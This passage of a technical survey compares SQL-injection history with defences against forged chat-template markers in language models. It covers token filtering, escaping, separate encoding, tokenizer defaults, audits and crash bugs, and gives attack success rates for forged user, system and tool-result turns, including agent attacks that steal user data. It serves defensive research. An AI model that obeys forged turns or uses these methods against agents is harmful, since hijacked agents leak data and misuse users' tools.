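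The campaign led to the March 2024 alert, in which CISA and the FBI asked software company executives to have their code formally reviewed for SQL injection flaws. The agencies noted that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007. They wanted companies to enforce parameterised queries throughout their products, and described sanitising input as brittle, hard to apply at scale and often easy to bypass.

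More than two years later, CISA was still making a similar case. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in the catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. That figure covers many weaknesses besides SQL injection. CISA attributes their survival to software companies' culture, not to technical difficulty.

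David C is probably right about the typical modern website, where typing a quotation mark into the login form will achieve nothing for an attacker. But his statement would be misleading if applied to software in general. MOVEit was a commercial product, and the 2026 flaws were in the core code of WordPress and Drupal, which other people use to build their sites.

### The part played by safe defaults

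Making prepared statements available was not enough to reduce SQL injection. David C puts its peak at around 2010, six years after MySQL introduced prepared statements and 12 years after rain.forest.puppy recommended passing values as parameters. He credits the decline since then partly to better defaults.

A safe default removes a decision that programmers would otherwise have to make correctly every time. In a framework such as Drupal, a programmer finds a user by passing the name to a function, and the framework writes the SQL and binds the value. The programmer usually has to bypass that function and write raw SQL to create a vulnerability. CISA and the FBI recommend that a company's own libraries make the safe method the default, and that automatic checks run when programmers submit changes.

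None of these sources measures how much of the improvement came from defaults. Other things changed in the same period, including tools that search code for injection flaws. Willison mentions Pysa, which Facebook built and tested on Instagram's several million lines of code. The timing still suggests that defaults account for much of the improvement. Parameterised queries made it possible to write a query that no value could subvert, but for years most programmers had to know about them and choose to use them, and many did not.

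Relying on a framework also concentrates the risk. The loop in Drupal exposed every site that ran an affected version on PostgreSQL, including sites whose own programmers had made no mistakes. The seven lines added to Drupal to fix it protected each of those sites as soon as its operator installed the update.

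## Removing, masking and renaming special tokens

The first defences against forged markers in chat models worked on the text itself, as did early web programmers' defences against SQL injection. They either search untrusted text for markers before the tokenizer encodes it, or change the markers so that an attacker doesn't know what to type. They need no retraining, and a developer can add one in a few lines of code.

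### Rejecting the message

Meta's 2023 chat code for Llama 2 wrote the chat template as text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, one pair of tags encloses each user message and another pair encloses the system message. The code joined these tags to the user's text and encoded the result as one string, so a user could type the tags and forge a system message.

Meta later added a check that searches every message in the conversation for the four tags. If it finds one, the user receives a fixed error message instead of the model's reply. Meta also advised developers to remove the tags from user prompts and to keep running separate classifiers for unsafe content.

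Rejection works well only if honest messages never contain a marker. Questions about cooking almost never do, but a programmer may well paste in a faulty Llama 2 prompt and ask what is wrong with it. Because the check covers the whole conversation, every later reply is also blocked until somebody removes that message. If an agent reads email, a stranger could stop its task by sending it a message that contains a marker.

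### Deleting markers until none is left

Deleting special tokens from a message keeps the rest of it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, modelled on SQL's prepared statements, that accepts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data separately. Its front end then combines them into a single text, with five reserved tokens as separators. An attacker could type the markers for these tokens, so the front end first deletes any such markers from the data. SQLCHECK needed escaping because an attacker could type its markers too.

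A single pass is not enough. If one marker sits inside another, deleting the inner one joins the two halves of the outer one, much as deleting quotation marks could restore a forbidden SQL word. StruQ therefore repeats the deletion:

1. Keep a copy of the text.
2. Delete every occurrence of each listed string.
3. Compare the result with the copy. If they differ, go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

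The loop always ends, because every pass that changes the text also shortens it. When it ends, the text contains none of the listed strings, since the last pass would have deleted any that remained. This is true for any input, even from an attacker who has read the code.

The sixth entry on StruQ's list is an ordinary string, not a special token. Chen and colleagues added it because they found in tests that attackers could use it in place of a genuine marker with some success. StruQ also removes the string from harmless documents that contain it.

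### Masking and labelling

Masking replaces each marker with a placeholder, which keeps the text on either side apart, so one pass is usually enough. The placeholder also shows the model that something is missing. Masking works only when the task doesn't depend on what the marker was. For example, a model can summarise a masked web page but can't correct a masked chat template.

Some software labels suspicious text and leaves the original words in place. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, labels any line that starts with a role name and a colon, so that the model treats the line as a quotation. The rule is aimed at text that looks like a role marker but contains no special token, and it depends on the model heeding the label. The framework is not documented as a complete defence against prompt injection.

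### Replacing characters

Escaping a marker means replacing some of its characters so that the tokenizer no longer recognises it. Yang and colleagues tested a version that swaps ordinary characters for wider ones that look much the same.

Other developers get escaping from a tool made for web pages, often without thinking about it. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, uses Handlebars, a program that fills in templates, as its default prompt format. Handlebars' standard placeholder escapes characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, while a second kind inserts text unchanged. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested which markers the standard placeholder leaves unchanged. HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets, so it altered every marker in formats that build their markers from them,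 including ChatML and Llama 3. It does not change square brackets or colons. Two of the six Llama 2 tags tested were unchanged, as was every marker in two formats based on headings or on role names with colons.

A developer who follows the Handlebars documentation is therefore protected only with some models' formats, and gets no warning about which. In Rashidi's trials with GPT-4o mini, escaping made attacks less successful only in formats whose markers it altered. The escaping in the 1998 online telephone directory had a similar gap.

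Escaping also works differently here than in SQL. A database reads O''Brian by a fixed rule and stores O'Brian. A language model has no fixed rule for restoring an escaped marker. It receives different text, and its developers have to hope that it treats that text as harmless.

### Renaming markers and keeping them secret

Renaming changes the markers and leaves the attacker's text unchanged. Boyd and Keromytis applied this idea to SQL in their 2004 paper *SQLrand*. Their tool appends a random number, the key, to every SQL keyword in an application's queries. With the key 123, `select` becomes `select123` and `where` becomes `where123`. The application still joins the visitor's input to the query as text.

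The query then goes to a proxy, a program between the application and the database. The proxy parses the query with a version of SQL's grammar that recognizes a keyword only if it has the key. If the query parses, the proxy removes the keys and sends standard SQL to the database. An attacker who types OR doesn't have the key, so the proxy treats the word as a name and rejects the query because it no longer parses.

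Boyd and Keromytis knew about prepared statements but thought they worked less well when an application assembles its queries from options the user picks. SQLrand was also easy to add to existing programs, and it delayed a query by at most about 6.5 milliseconds. It stopped injections through number fields in PHP-Nuke, a program for running websites, where magic quotes had given no protection.

It also blocked a known attack on the bulletin-board program phpBB, but phpBB revealed the key to the visitor in that test. By default, phpBB displayed the SQL query whenever a search returned nothing, and a rejected query returns nothing.

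*PachyRand* (Locasto and Keromytis) later moved the renaming of SQL keywords into the driver that connects Java programs to PostgreSQL. *Preventing injection attacks through automated randomization of keywords* (Willenson) automated the renaming and kept the altered keywords out of anything the program shows its users, which would have prevented the phpBB leak. Perkins, Eikenberry and Coglio (2016) proposed the technique for the large amount of existing SQL code that is impractical to rewrite. It seems to have remained mostly a research technique for protecting old programs, while official advice settled on parameterised queries.

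The operator of a chat model can do something similar by editing the tokenizer's files to change the strings that produce the reserved ids. The ids and their embedding vectors stay the same, but typing an old marker now produces ordinary tokens. The tokenizer plays the role of SQLrand's proxy, with the new strings as the key.

If the developer of an open-weight model chooses the new strings, they are not secret, because the developer publishes the template and tokenizer with the model. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows every marker and conclude that "secrecy is no defense". An operator could choose private names for one server, but would have to keep them out of error messages and anything else users can see, which phpBB failed to do with its key.

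Renaming special tokens would protect a chat model less than SQLrand protects a database, even if the new names stayed secret. SQLrand's proxy does not recognize a keyword without the key. A chat model still receives the old marker as a series of ordinary tokens, and it may treat them as the start of a new turn.

### How models respond to imitated templates

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured how much a forged template adds to an attack. The same malicious instruction was planted in tool results in two forms. The first was plain text with a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The second used the model's own template to put that sentence in a forged system message and the instruction in a forged user message. On AgentDojo, the average success rate across six open-weight models was 5.18% with plain text and 32.05% with the forged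 template. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step.

The increase varied widely between models. The rate for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51.4%, while the rate for Grok-2 rose from 6.1% to 19.3%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template has weaker separators, so imitating them gives the attacker less authority. On InjecAgent, a second set of tests for agents, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The models ran on commercial hosting services, so some may have received the typed markers as reserved ids and others as ordinary tokens.

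Chang and colleagues considered an obvious remedy, deleting the template's markers from tool results. They altered the templates slightly, so that a filter looking for the exact strings would miss them, and repeated the attacks on three of the models. The altered templates were less effective than the originals but still worked better than plain text on all three. The experiment measured only how the models responded to the altered text and did not test any particular filter.

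Chen and colleagues had found much the same when they attacked their own system, StruQ. Without StruQ's training, attacks using the most effective of nine near-copies of its separators succeeded 96% of the time on both models tested, the same rate as with the exact separators. The filter lets such near-copies through, and the training cut the rate to 1%. *MetaBreak* (2025), a study of jailbreaks against online chat services, found that removing special tokens was less effective than expected, because attackers can evade the removal with ordinary tokens.

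Chang and colleagues' results are also evidence against relying on secret templates. They attacked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose templates are unpublished, using seven templates borrowed from open-weight models. On average, the borrowed templates succeeded in about 16% of cases on both the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks, compared with 4.4% and 7.6% for plain text. Against Gemini on AgentDojo, however, most borrowed templates did worse than plain text. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates similar to the open ones. If so, attackers can approximate an unpublished template, but the test doesn't show how well a random one would protect a model.

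Their evidence on replacing characters is more encouraging. When they rewrote the templates in lookalike characters, the attack lost nearly all its advantage over plain text. On Qwen3, for example, it succeeded in 17.5% of cases, the same rate as plain text, compared with 54.8% for the unaltered template. Yang and colleagues found much less benefit from using this replacement as a defense, in tests where an attack counted as successful if the model merely printed a string.

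Chang and colleagues also tried two detectors, programs that classify text as a likely injection. Both lowered the success rate of every version of the attack. However, when a detector flags anything in a tool result, it removes the whole result, so the agents completed fewer of their users' legitimate tasks. With the detectors on, a long persuasive conversation succeeded less often when formatted with forged markers than when written in plain text, which suggests that the detectors were triggered mainly by the markers.

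### What a list of markers can cover

SQL blacklists failed because attacks had endless variants and because some words were dangerous only in certain positions. Exact markers have neither problem. The five models that Yang and colleagues tested each have between 4 and 13 special tokens in their templates. These tokens never serve a structural purpose inside a message, so a filter can remove them all without parsing the message.

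Yang and colleagues checked this with 16,415 altered copies of markers. With no defence, 27.3% of the copies still put a reserved id into the model's input. Filters that listed the markers stopped all of them. Filtering can therefore block the reserved ids themselves completely, which it never managed with SQL injection, but it also damages any legitimate text that contains a marker.

The filter's list must include every marker in the model's chat template. More than half of the 256 tokenizers in Yang and colleagues' audit fail to register at least one of their templates' markers as special, and Zhan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B the unregistered markers include those around tool results. A developer who copies the tokenizer's list of special tokens will miss them. The filter must also run last, because a later program could turn harmless text back into a marker.

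A chat template defines its markers exactly, but nobody can list all the text that a model treats like a marker, because the model's response to similar text comes from training and differs from one model to another. Some misleading text contains no marker-like string. Edelman and colleagues found that content alone, without fake structure, often misled every model they tested about who had sent a message.

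A developer can add known lookalikes to the filter, as Chen and colleagues did with their sixth string, but this only protects against imitations that somebody has already found. It also brings back the problem of Tim O'Reilly's apostrophe, because lookalikes are ordinary text that honest people also use. For instance, the *enclawed* rule about role names and colons also labels lines in a pasted support transcript where "User:" introduces the customer's questions.

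## Encoding untrusted text so that it cannot produce a special token

Filters have to search untrusted text for markers because the tokenizer would otherwise turn them into reserved ids. A server can avoid this search by writing the template's special tokens directly as ids and passing untrusted text through an encoder that cannot output those ids. Any marker in the text is then encoded as ordinary tokens, which makes this method the closest equivalent chat models have to a parameterised query.

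Much chat software only appears to work this way. A program that calls a model usually sends a list of messages, with the role and the content in separate fields. The server then typically writes them all into the chat template as text and encodes the whole string, including the markers, at once. This loses the separation, much as PDO does when it emulates prepared statements.

Mistral AI changed its tokenizer to avoid this. According to the company's *Control Tokens*, version 1 wrote the marks around a user's message as ordinary text, so users could type the same marks. Since version 2, these marks have been token ids with no text form, and they have printed names only so that people can discuss them. The tokenizer encodes each message separately and puts the ids around the result.

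### The condition and why it holds

Yang and colleagues state exactly what such an encoder has to achieve. Let *C* be the set of reserved ids that the chat template uses, and let *E*(*t*) be the ids that the encoder *E* produces from a text *t*. Nobody can forge a special token through text if

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*.

Encoding untrusted text should never produce a reserved id, whatever the text contains. The usual encoder does not meet this requirement even in the simplest case, where the text is just a marker.

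An ordinary tokenizer works in roughly four steps:

1. It searches the text for the strings in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with its id.
2. It standardises the remaining text and cuts it into chunks.
3. It merges the bytes of each chunk into ordinary tokens by byte pair encoding.
4. It adds any marks that the model expects around a text, such as a start-of-text token.

Only the first and last steps produce reserved ids. Without those steps, every id in the output comes from byte pair encoding. In the Qwen vocabulary described earlier, ordinary entries have ids from 0 to 151,642, and special tokens start at 151,643. Byte pair encoding can only produce ids in the first range, so the output cannot contain a special token.

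That argument holds for every possible text because it does not depend on what the text contains. Binding a value in SQL is safe for the same reason. However, the condition does not cover lookalikes.

### Two constructions from September 2026

Yang and colleagues call their method nameless tokenization, because the special tokens keep their ids and embedding vectors but lose the strings that name them. Their software makes a copy of the model's tokenizer, empties its table of added tokens and removes the step that inserts start-of-text marks. It uses this copy for all text. For each conversation, it then does the following:

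1. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder where each message should go.
2. It cuts the result at every marker and writes the reserved id there. All these markers come from the template, since the messages are not in it yet.
3. It puts the messages back and encodes everything between one special token and the next as a single piece.

The last step avoids token combinations that were rare in the model's training data. These could appear if the software encoded the template's role names and line breaks separately from the message, because both are ordinary text that byte pair encoding may merge with the start of the message. In tests on five models from different tokenizer families, the method produced the same token ids as the standard method for every prompt that contained no attack. The method uses only the filled-in template, so the same program works for every family.

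Zhan and colleagues' source-aware encoder divides the prompt by trust. It separately encodes the trusted text before an untrusted passage, the passage itself, and the trusted text after it. For the passage, it uses a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't search for added tokens. Tokens cannot merge across the two boundaries, but this made the prompt at most one token longer in 120 test cases on each of two models. Decoding the token ids returns the original text byte for byte, whereas StruQ's filter produces the same output whether or not the text contained a marker.

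This encoding rarely changes the token ids of harmless text. Zhan and colleagues encoded 562 harmless tool results from two sets of agent tests with the tokenizers of three models, and no token ids changed. The ids do change when a document quotes a special-token marker, such as in a guide to chat templates, but no text is lost.

The argument from id ranges doesn't hold for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, because five of its tool-marker ids lie inside the ordinary vocabulary. Byte pair encoding could therefore produce them even when the special-token table is empty. Zhan and colleagues prevent this by dividing the text into the fewest vocabulary entries possible without using any of the five ids. Such a division always exists because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes.

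They also warn about two shortcuts that seem to work. One is to call the byte pair encoding program directly, which avoids the table but also skips the text preparation in step 2. The result loses some accents and any spaces at the start of the text, and emoji produce no tokens. A developer would probably test this shortcut on a few markers and see nothing wrong, because markers consist of plain keyboard characters.

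The other shortcut is a setting that already exists in the most widely used tokenizer library.

### Switches and defaults in common software

Hugging Face runs the main public hub for open-weight models and maintains Transformers, a library for using them. The library's tokenizers have a `split_special_tokens` setting, which Willison dates to version 4.32.0 in August 2023. When it is on, the tokenizer encodes a special token's marker in the text as ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's documentation says the setting is off by default. It applies only to tokens that the model's configuration file declares special, and it gives no warning about the others.

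OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a more cautious default. If a text contains a special token's marker, tiktoken raises an error and encodes nothing. This is safe, but like Meta's check for Llama 2, it also rejects harmless messages that contain a marker. A programmer can avoid the error in two ways. Adding the marker to the list of allowed special tokens makes tiktoken output the reserved id, so untrusted text can produce the special token again. Emptying the list `disallowed_special` makes tiktoken encode the marker as ordinary text. PyTorch uses the second method in torchtune, its library for fine-tuning models. Both methods stop the error, so a programmer who only wants the program to run has no particular reason to choose the safe one.

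The template code in llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, can track where text came from. It returns the filled-in template as a series of pieces, each flagged as user input or not, so a server could look for markers only in the pieces that came from the template. Developers have to turn this feature on, however, and llama.cpp's own server did not use it in a build from February 2026. In that build, *server-common.cpp* passes the filled-in template on as one plain string. For text-only models, *server-context.cpp* then encodes the string with special-token recognition on. The server's separate tokenizing function has a setting, `parse_special`, that treats markers as plain text when it is off, but it is on by default, according to llama.cpp's documentation.

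vLLM passed typed markers to the model as reserved ids in Zhan and colleagues' test of version 0.11.0, but its behaviour depends on the tokenizer. For Mistral's, vLLM has separate code that hands the list of messages to Mistral's own chat encoder. A comment in that code warns programmers never to use the plain text encoder for chats.

Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that Mistral's library converts a request directly into token ids, while Transformers converts it into a string first. Mistral's statement that users can never inject a control token is therefore true only when its own library does the encoding. Yang and colleagues forged turns in Ministral 3 8B, one of Mistral's newer models, by using standard tokenization, which gives the reserved ids text forms again. An operator who wants the guarantee has to check which program encodes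 the text, because the choice of model does not ensure it.

### What two audits found

Yang and colleagues audited 256 chat tokenizers by putting markers into a user message in several ways, such as alone, inside a sentence or in different Unicode forms, and checking whether a reserved id came out. All 256 failed with default settings, and 56.6% still failed with `split_special_tokens` on. The sample started with 400 repositories, but they excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running code from the repository.

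With the setting on, about 50 of the 59 Qwen tokenizers and 13 of the 18 DeepSeek tokenizers still produced reserved ids, but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI did. The setting also let through 5.1% of the altered markers that Yang and colleagues had used to test filters, while nameless tokenization let through none.

Zhan and colleagues similarly audited 400 popular chat models, which they grouped into 67 distinct configurations because many share a tokenizer. They encoded every added token with the setting off and on, and noted which remained a single id. They then counted a token only if typing its marker into a message put an id into the prompt that would not otherwise be there. In 33 of the 67 configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models (64%), the setting left at least one tool or reasoning marker exposed. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13 such markers, while Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss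 models had none.

The two percentages differ partly because the teams selected models differently and counted different sets of tokens. Both audits measured what people download, which may not match what companies run. But the teams worked separately and found the same gap in the same place.

The cause is a label in the configuration file that declares each added token special or not. Developers often declare the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning as not special, probably to keep them in the output. Hugging Face's documentation says that software can skip special tokens when it turns a model's output back into text, and a program that runs an agent would have more trouble finding the tool call without the markers around it. The same label also decides which tokens `split_special_tokens` covers, so untrusted input can still produce the markers declared as not special.

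The gap matters most for agents, because the exposed markers include those around tool results. Both September constructions avoid it by removing the whole table of added tokens for untrusted text, regardless of how each token is labeled.

### Crashing the server

Forged special tokens can also crash the software that serves a model. Ding and Xu demonstrated this on several serving programs in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025. They used short text messages that contained markers for an image or video but had neither attached.

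The flaw in vLLM shows how this happens. When a user attaches a picture, the server puts a placeholder token into the prompt and stores the picture's dimensions in a separate list. Later, it looks up the dimensions for each placeholder. If the placeholder came from typed text, the list has no matching entry and the lookup fails. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In vllm* reports that in some installations the process then exits, and capacity stays reduced until somebody restarts it. Because one server often handles many customers' requests, one customer's message can interrupt service for the others.

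Ding and Xu reported such crashes to ten organisations and projects in July and August 2025. Google, NVIDIA's cloud service, Microsoft and vLLM are listed as having fixed them. Four projects, including Ollama and SGLang, had not responded, and Meta judged that attackers could disrupt only their own service. OSV's record of the vLLM flaw, *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), was published in May 2026. It rates the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 and lists every version from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected. Ding and Xu also searched automatically for ways to read or change other users' conversations, and found none.

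Separate encoding should prevent these crashes completely, because typed text would never produce a placeholder's id. It works better here than against attacks on the model itself, because the server, like a database, follows fixed rules. It compares ids exactly when it counts placeholders, so a lookalike has no effect.

The server still has to insert placeholders for genuine pictures. vLLM and llama.cpp both write these as text, so a developer who encodes a whole message as untrusted text could stop pictures from working. The server therefore has to keep track of the placeholders it wrote and treat them as trusted.

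This may be one reason the existing switch has been hard to use. Ding and Xu state in a slide that almost no open model enables Hugging Face's protection and that serving programs fail to start when it is on. At least one program, MindIE-LLM, a server for Huawei's Ascend chips, has since overcome this. A contributor, muziyuhui666, changed the program to set `split_special_tokens` according to the type of model. In the contributor's tests with a model that accepts images, the server started reliably, handled normal requests containing images, and kept running after a malicious request.

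Ding and Xu compare the fault to SQL injection and attribute it to mixing control and data in one stream. Their closing advice, however, is to sanitise special tokens. A complete filter would also prevent these crashes, but it would interfere with legitimate messages that mention the markers, as filters usually do.

### Supplied ids and wrong labels

An encoder can block special tokens only in text that passes through it, and llama.cpp's server also accepts prompts as lists of token ids or as mixtures of ids and strings. Applications that do their own encoding need this option so that they can insert special tokens directly as ids. But anyone else who can send ids to the server can insert special tokens too. An operator therefore has to restrict this option to trusted programs, just as a website would not let visitors write the text of a prepared statement.

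If an application fills in the chat template itself and sends the server one finished string, no encoder can distinguish the template's markers from identical ones in untrusted text. The application has to send the messages separately or encode them before joining them.

Text can also arrive with the wrong label. Suppose a developer copies a web page into the system message. The encoder stops the page from opening a new turn, but the page is already inside a genuine system turn with the developer's authority, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. Zhan and colleagues assume that the operator can identify the untrusted parts of a prompt, and their encoder doesn't protect against text mistakenly marked as trusted. Nameless tokenization encodes every message in the same way, so it prevents forged markers even in mislabelled text, but it still places the text under whatever role the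 application gave it.

Role names are part of the prompt's structure even when they arrive as data. Some templates build a marker by inserting the request's role field between two fixed strings. If the application lets an untrusted user set that field, the user can control who appears to be speaking, much as visitors to Drupal sites could choose the names of placeholders. Accepting only a short list of roles solves this, as a list of permitted columns does in SQL. With its flags on, llama.cpp treats a marker built from the role field as user input, so such a template stops working properly, but an outsider cannot use it to create a special token.

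Labels can also get lost while the server assembles the prompt. When llama.cpp's template code concatenates two pieces of text, each keeps its own flag. But operations that join several pieces into one new string are documented to mark the result as user input only if every piece was user input. If a template joined user input to its own text with such an operation, the result would be marked as trusted, and a server relying on the flags would turn any markers in it into reserved ids. It would be safer to mark the whole string as untrusted if any piece is untrusted.

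## Removal and separation compared in tests

Separate encoding guarantees which token ids the model receives, but the model may still obey a forged turn made of ordinary tokens because it resembles a real one. Yang and colleagues therefore tested removal and separation on five open-weight models: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-20B.

The system message set one of three simple tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, deciding whether one statement followed from another, or answering a question with words copied from a passage. The user message contained one of 296 texts to work on, with an attack at the end. Every attack gave the same instruction, to drop the task and print a particular string, and succeeded if the string appeared in the reply. The attacks differed only in the text that introduced this instruction.

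Yang and colleagues compared their method, nameless tokenization, with three ways of cleaning the text: deleting the markers, masking them with a placeholder, and escaping them with wider characters.

### Reserved ids that get through

Filters and separation both kept out every reserved id when tested with Yang and colleagues' altered markers. The `split_special_tokens` switch let through 5.1% of the markers on average but did much worse on some models. It let through 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B because that model's configuration declares six of the eight markers in its chat template as not special.

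### Attacks that succeed

The results for the attacks were much less clear. The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent, when the system message contained only the task.

| Attack | No defence | Deletion | Masking | Escaping | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Lookalike user turn | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
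| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

The row for tool results covers only Ministral and Qwen3.8, because the other three templates have no tool role.

The forged user turn ends the genuine user message, adds a short fake assistant reply, and opens a new user message containing the instruction. The attack succeeded 74.6% of the time after deletion and 92.8% with separation. Deletion removes the marker's text as well as its id, whereas separation leaves the text in the model's input. About two thirds of the difference comes from Ministral, where the attack succeeded 7.8% of the time after deletion and 67.2% with separation. On Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS, it succeeded at least 98% of the time with either defence.

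This advantage of deletion would largely disappear against an attacker who also tried the lookalike attack. That attack uses misspelled markers, which the filters don't recognise, and it succeeded 93.0% of the time under every defence. The attack may work because models identify the speaker by style more than by tags, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

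All four defences made the forged system turn more successful on average. Without a defence, it succeeded only 46.9% of the time, less often than the same instruction with no disguise. The attack puts its instruction in a forged system turn and then opens a new, empty user turn. Without the reserved ids, all of this text stays inside the genuine user message that the model is answering, which Yang and colleagues say is why the model complies more often. The average combines opposite effects, since separation raised the rate from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama but lowered it from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8.

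An attacker gains little from the increase, since the forged user turn already worked better. But the increase shows that removing a reserved id can change where an instruction appears to be, which may help the attacker.

Separation did best against forged tool results, which succeeded 7.4% of the time under separation and 34.0% after deletion. Yang and colleagues argue that a model has no reason to treat text as a tool result unless reserved ids mark it as one. The evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen3.8, where separation cut the rate from 66.2% to 14.5% and deletion left it unchanged. The attack never succeeded on Ministral, even without a defense.

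Oddly, masking made Ministral more vulnerable to forged tool results and forged system turns, which each succeeded 0.0% of the time with no defence and 76.7% after masking. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. A developer who picks a placeholder because it looks harmless should probably test it on the model they are using.

### Damage to innocent text

None of the defences affected the three ordinary tasks. This is to be expected, because the ordinary texts contained no markers and all the methods encoded them identically. Accuracy was 89.1% with no defence and 88.9% with separation, and four of the five models scored the same under every defence. The small difference came from GPT-OSS, whose output varied slightly between runs.

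Yang and colleagues wrote 200 further items to test what happens when markers do appear. Each contained a short transcript with some of the model's own markers in it, like one a programmer might paste from a log. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of question.

| Question | No defence | Deletion | Masking | Escaping | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the text exactly | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 |
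| Name the first marker | 20.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 81.2 |
| Count the markers | 6.4 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 39.6 | 42.8 |
| Black out every marker | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 41.6 |
| All questions | 8.5 | 2.2 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 59.9 |

The models did badly even with no defence. According to Yang and colleagues, a model that copies a marker has to output the reserved id, which ends its reply. Separation avoids much of this problem, but masking and escaping were both better for blacking out markers. Masking preserves each marker's position, which is enough for counting markers or blacking them out but not for copying them.

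The transcripts were artificial, so the scores show how badly a filter damages text that contains markers, not how often such text turns up.

Zhan and colleagues tested their own encoder on 57 harmless agent tasks involving banking, a workplace chat service and travel. The agents completed 69.0% of the tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, and the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 14 points. The encoder rarely changes any token of a harmless tool result, so there is little reason to expect a large drop in completed tasks.

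### Holding the text fixed

Yang and colleagues used the forged user turn to estimate how much of an attack's success comes from the reserved ids and how much from the text of the markers. The attack succeeded on average 62.4% of the time with the plain instruction, 92.8% with the markers as ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with the markers as reserved ids. By this measure, the text added 30.4 points and the ids only 7.1, which was less than the researchers had expected.

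Zhan and colleagues asked the same question about agents and got a very different answer. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the model has a task from its user and reads a tool result containing an attack. Some attacks call a harmful tool directly, and others try to steal the user's data. Zhan and colleagues took 400 cases of each kind. Their forged text closes the tool result, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then opens a user turn. They encoded it in three ways:

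- Reserved: each marker becomes its reserved id, as with default settings.
- Split: each marker becomes several ordinary tokens, as with separation.
- Matched: each marker keeps its reserved id, but some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result become more tokens than usual.

All three decode to exactly the same text. The Matched version is there because splitting the markers does two things. It removes the reserved ids, and it makes the prompt between 7 and 33 tokens longer. An unusual sequence of tokens might affect the model by itself, so Zhan and colleagues cut up ordinary words until the Matched prompt was exactly as long as the Split prompt. These two prompts then have the same text and the same number of tokens, and the markers have reserved ids only in the Matched prompt. The value of the ids to the attacker is

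Δ = success rate(Matched) − success rate(Split).

A fourth version, Plain, replaces the markers with role labels in ordinary words, so its text differs from that of the other three. The table gives success rates in per cent and Δ in percentage points.

| Model | Attack | Plain | Split | Matched | Reserved | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
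| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

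Removing the reserved ids cut the success rate by 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, but by only 8.1 and 0.5 points on Qwen3-8B. The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Reserved and Matched were never more than 1.7 points apart.

The large gaps look reliable. Zhan and colleagues ran every comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was significant in every run. Only one of the eight gaps, for data stealing on Qwen3-8B, failed this test. They also drew new samples of cases for all but one of the comparisons and tried different software for running the models. On Llama the gap was about 55 points with either program. Moving the extra tokens right next to the markers made a difference only on Llama, where one of the two placements reduced the gap for direct harm to 44 points. The gap of 8.1 points on Qwen3-8B is less certain. It was 4.9 and 6.9 points in two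 other samples and 7.1 points on the whole benchmark.

Chang and colleagues had earlier found that their attack on Qwen3 lost its advantage over plain text when they rewrote the template in similar-looking characters. The rewrite changed both the text and the token ids, so the result couldn't show which mattered. The same-text design separates the two effects by keeping the attacker's characters the same.

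### One model in both studies

Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the disagreement between them can't be only a matter of which models they chose. In Yang and colleagues' test, the plain instruction succeeded 63.2% of the time on this model. The forged user turn succeeded 99.7% of the time with ordinary tokens and 100.0% with reserved ids. The subtractions are:

- Text of the markers: 99.7 − 63.2 = 36.5 points
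- Reserved ids: 100.0 − 99.7 = 0.3 points

For direct harm in Zhan and colleagues' test, the subtraction is:

- Reserved ids: 97.8 − 39.7 = 58.1 points, or 58.2 before rounding
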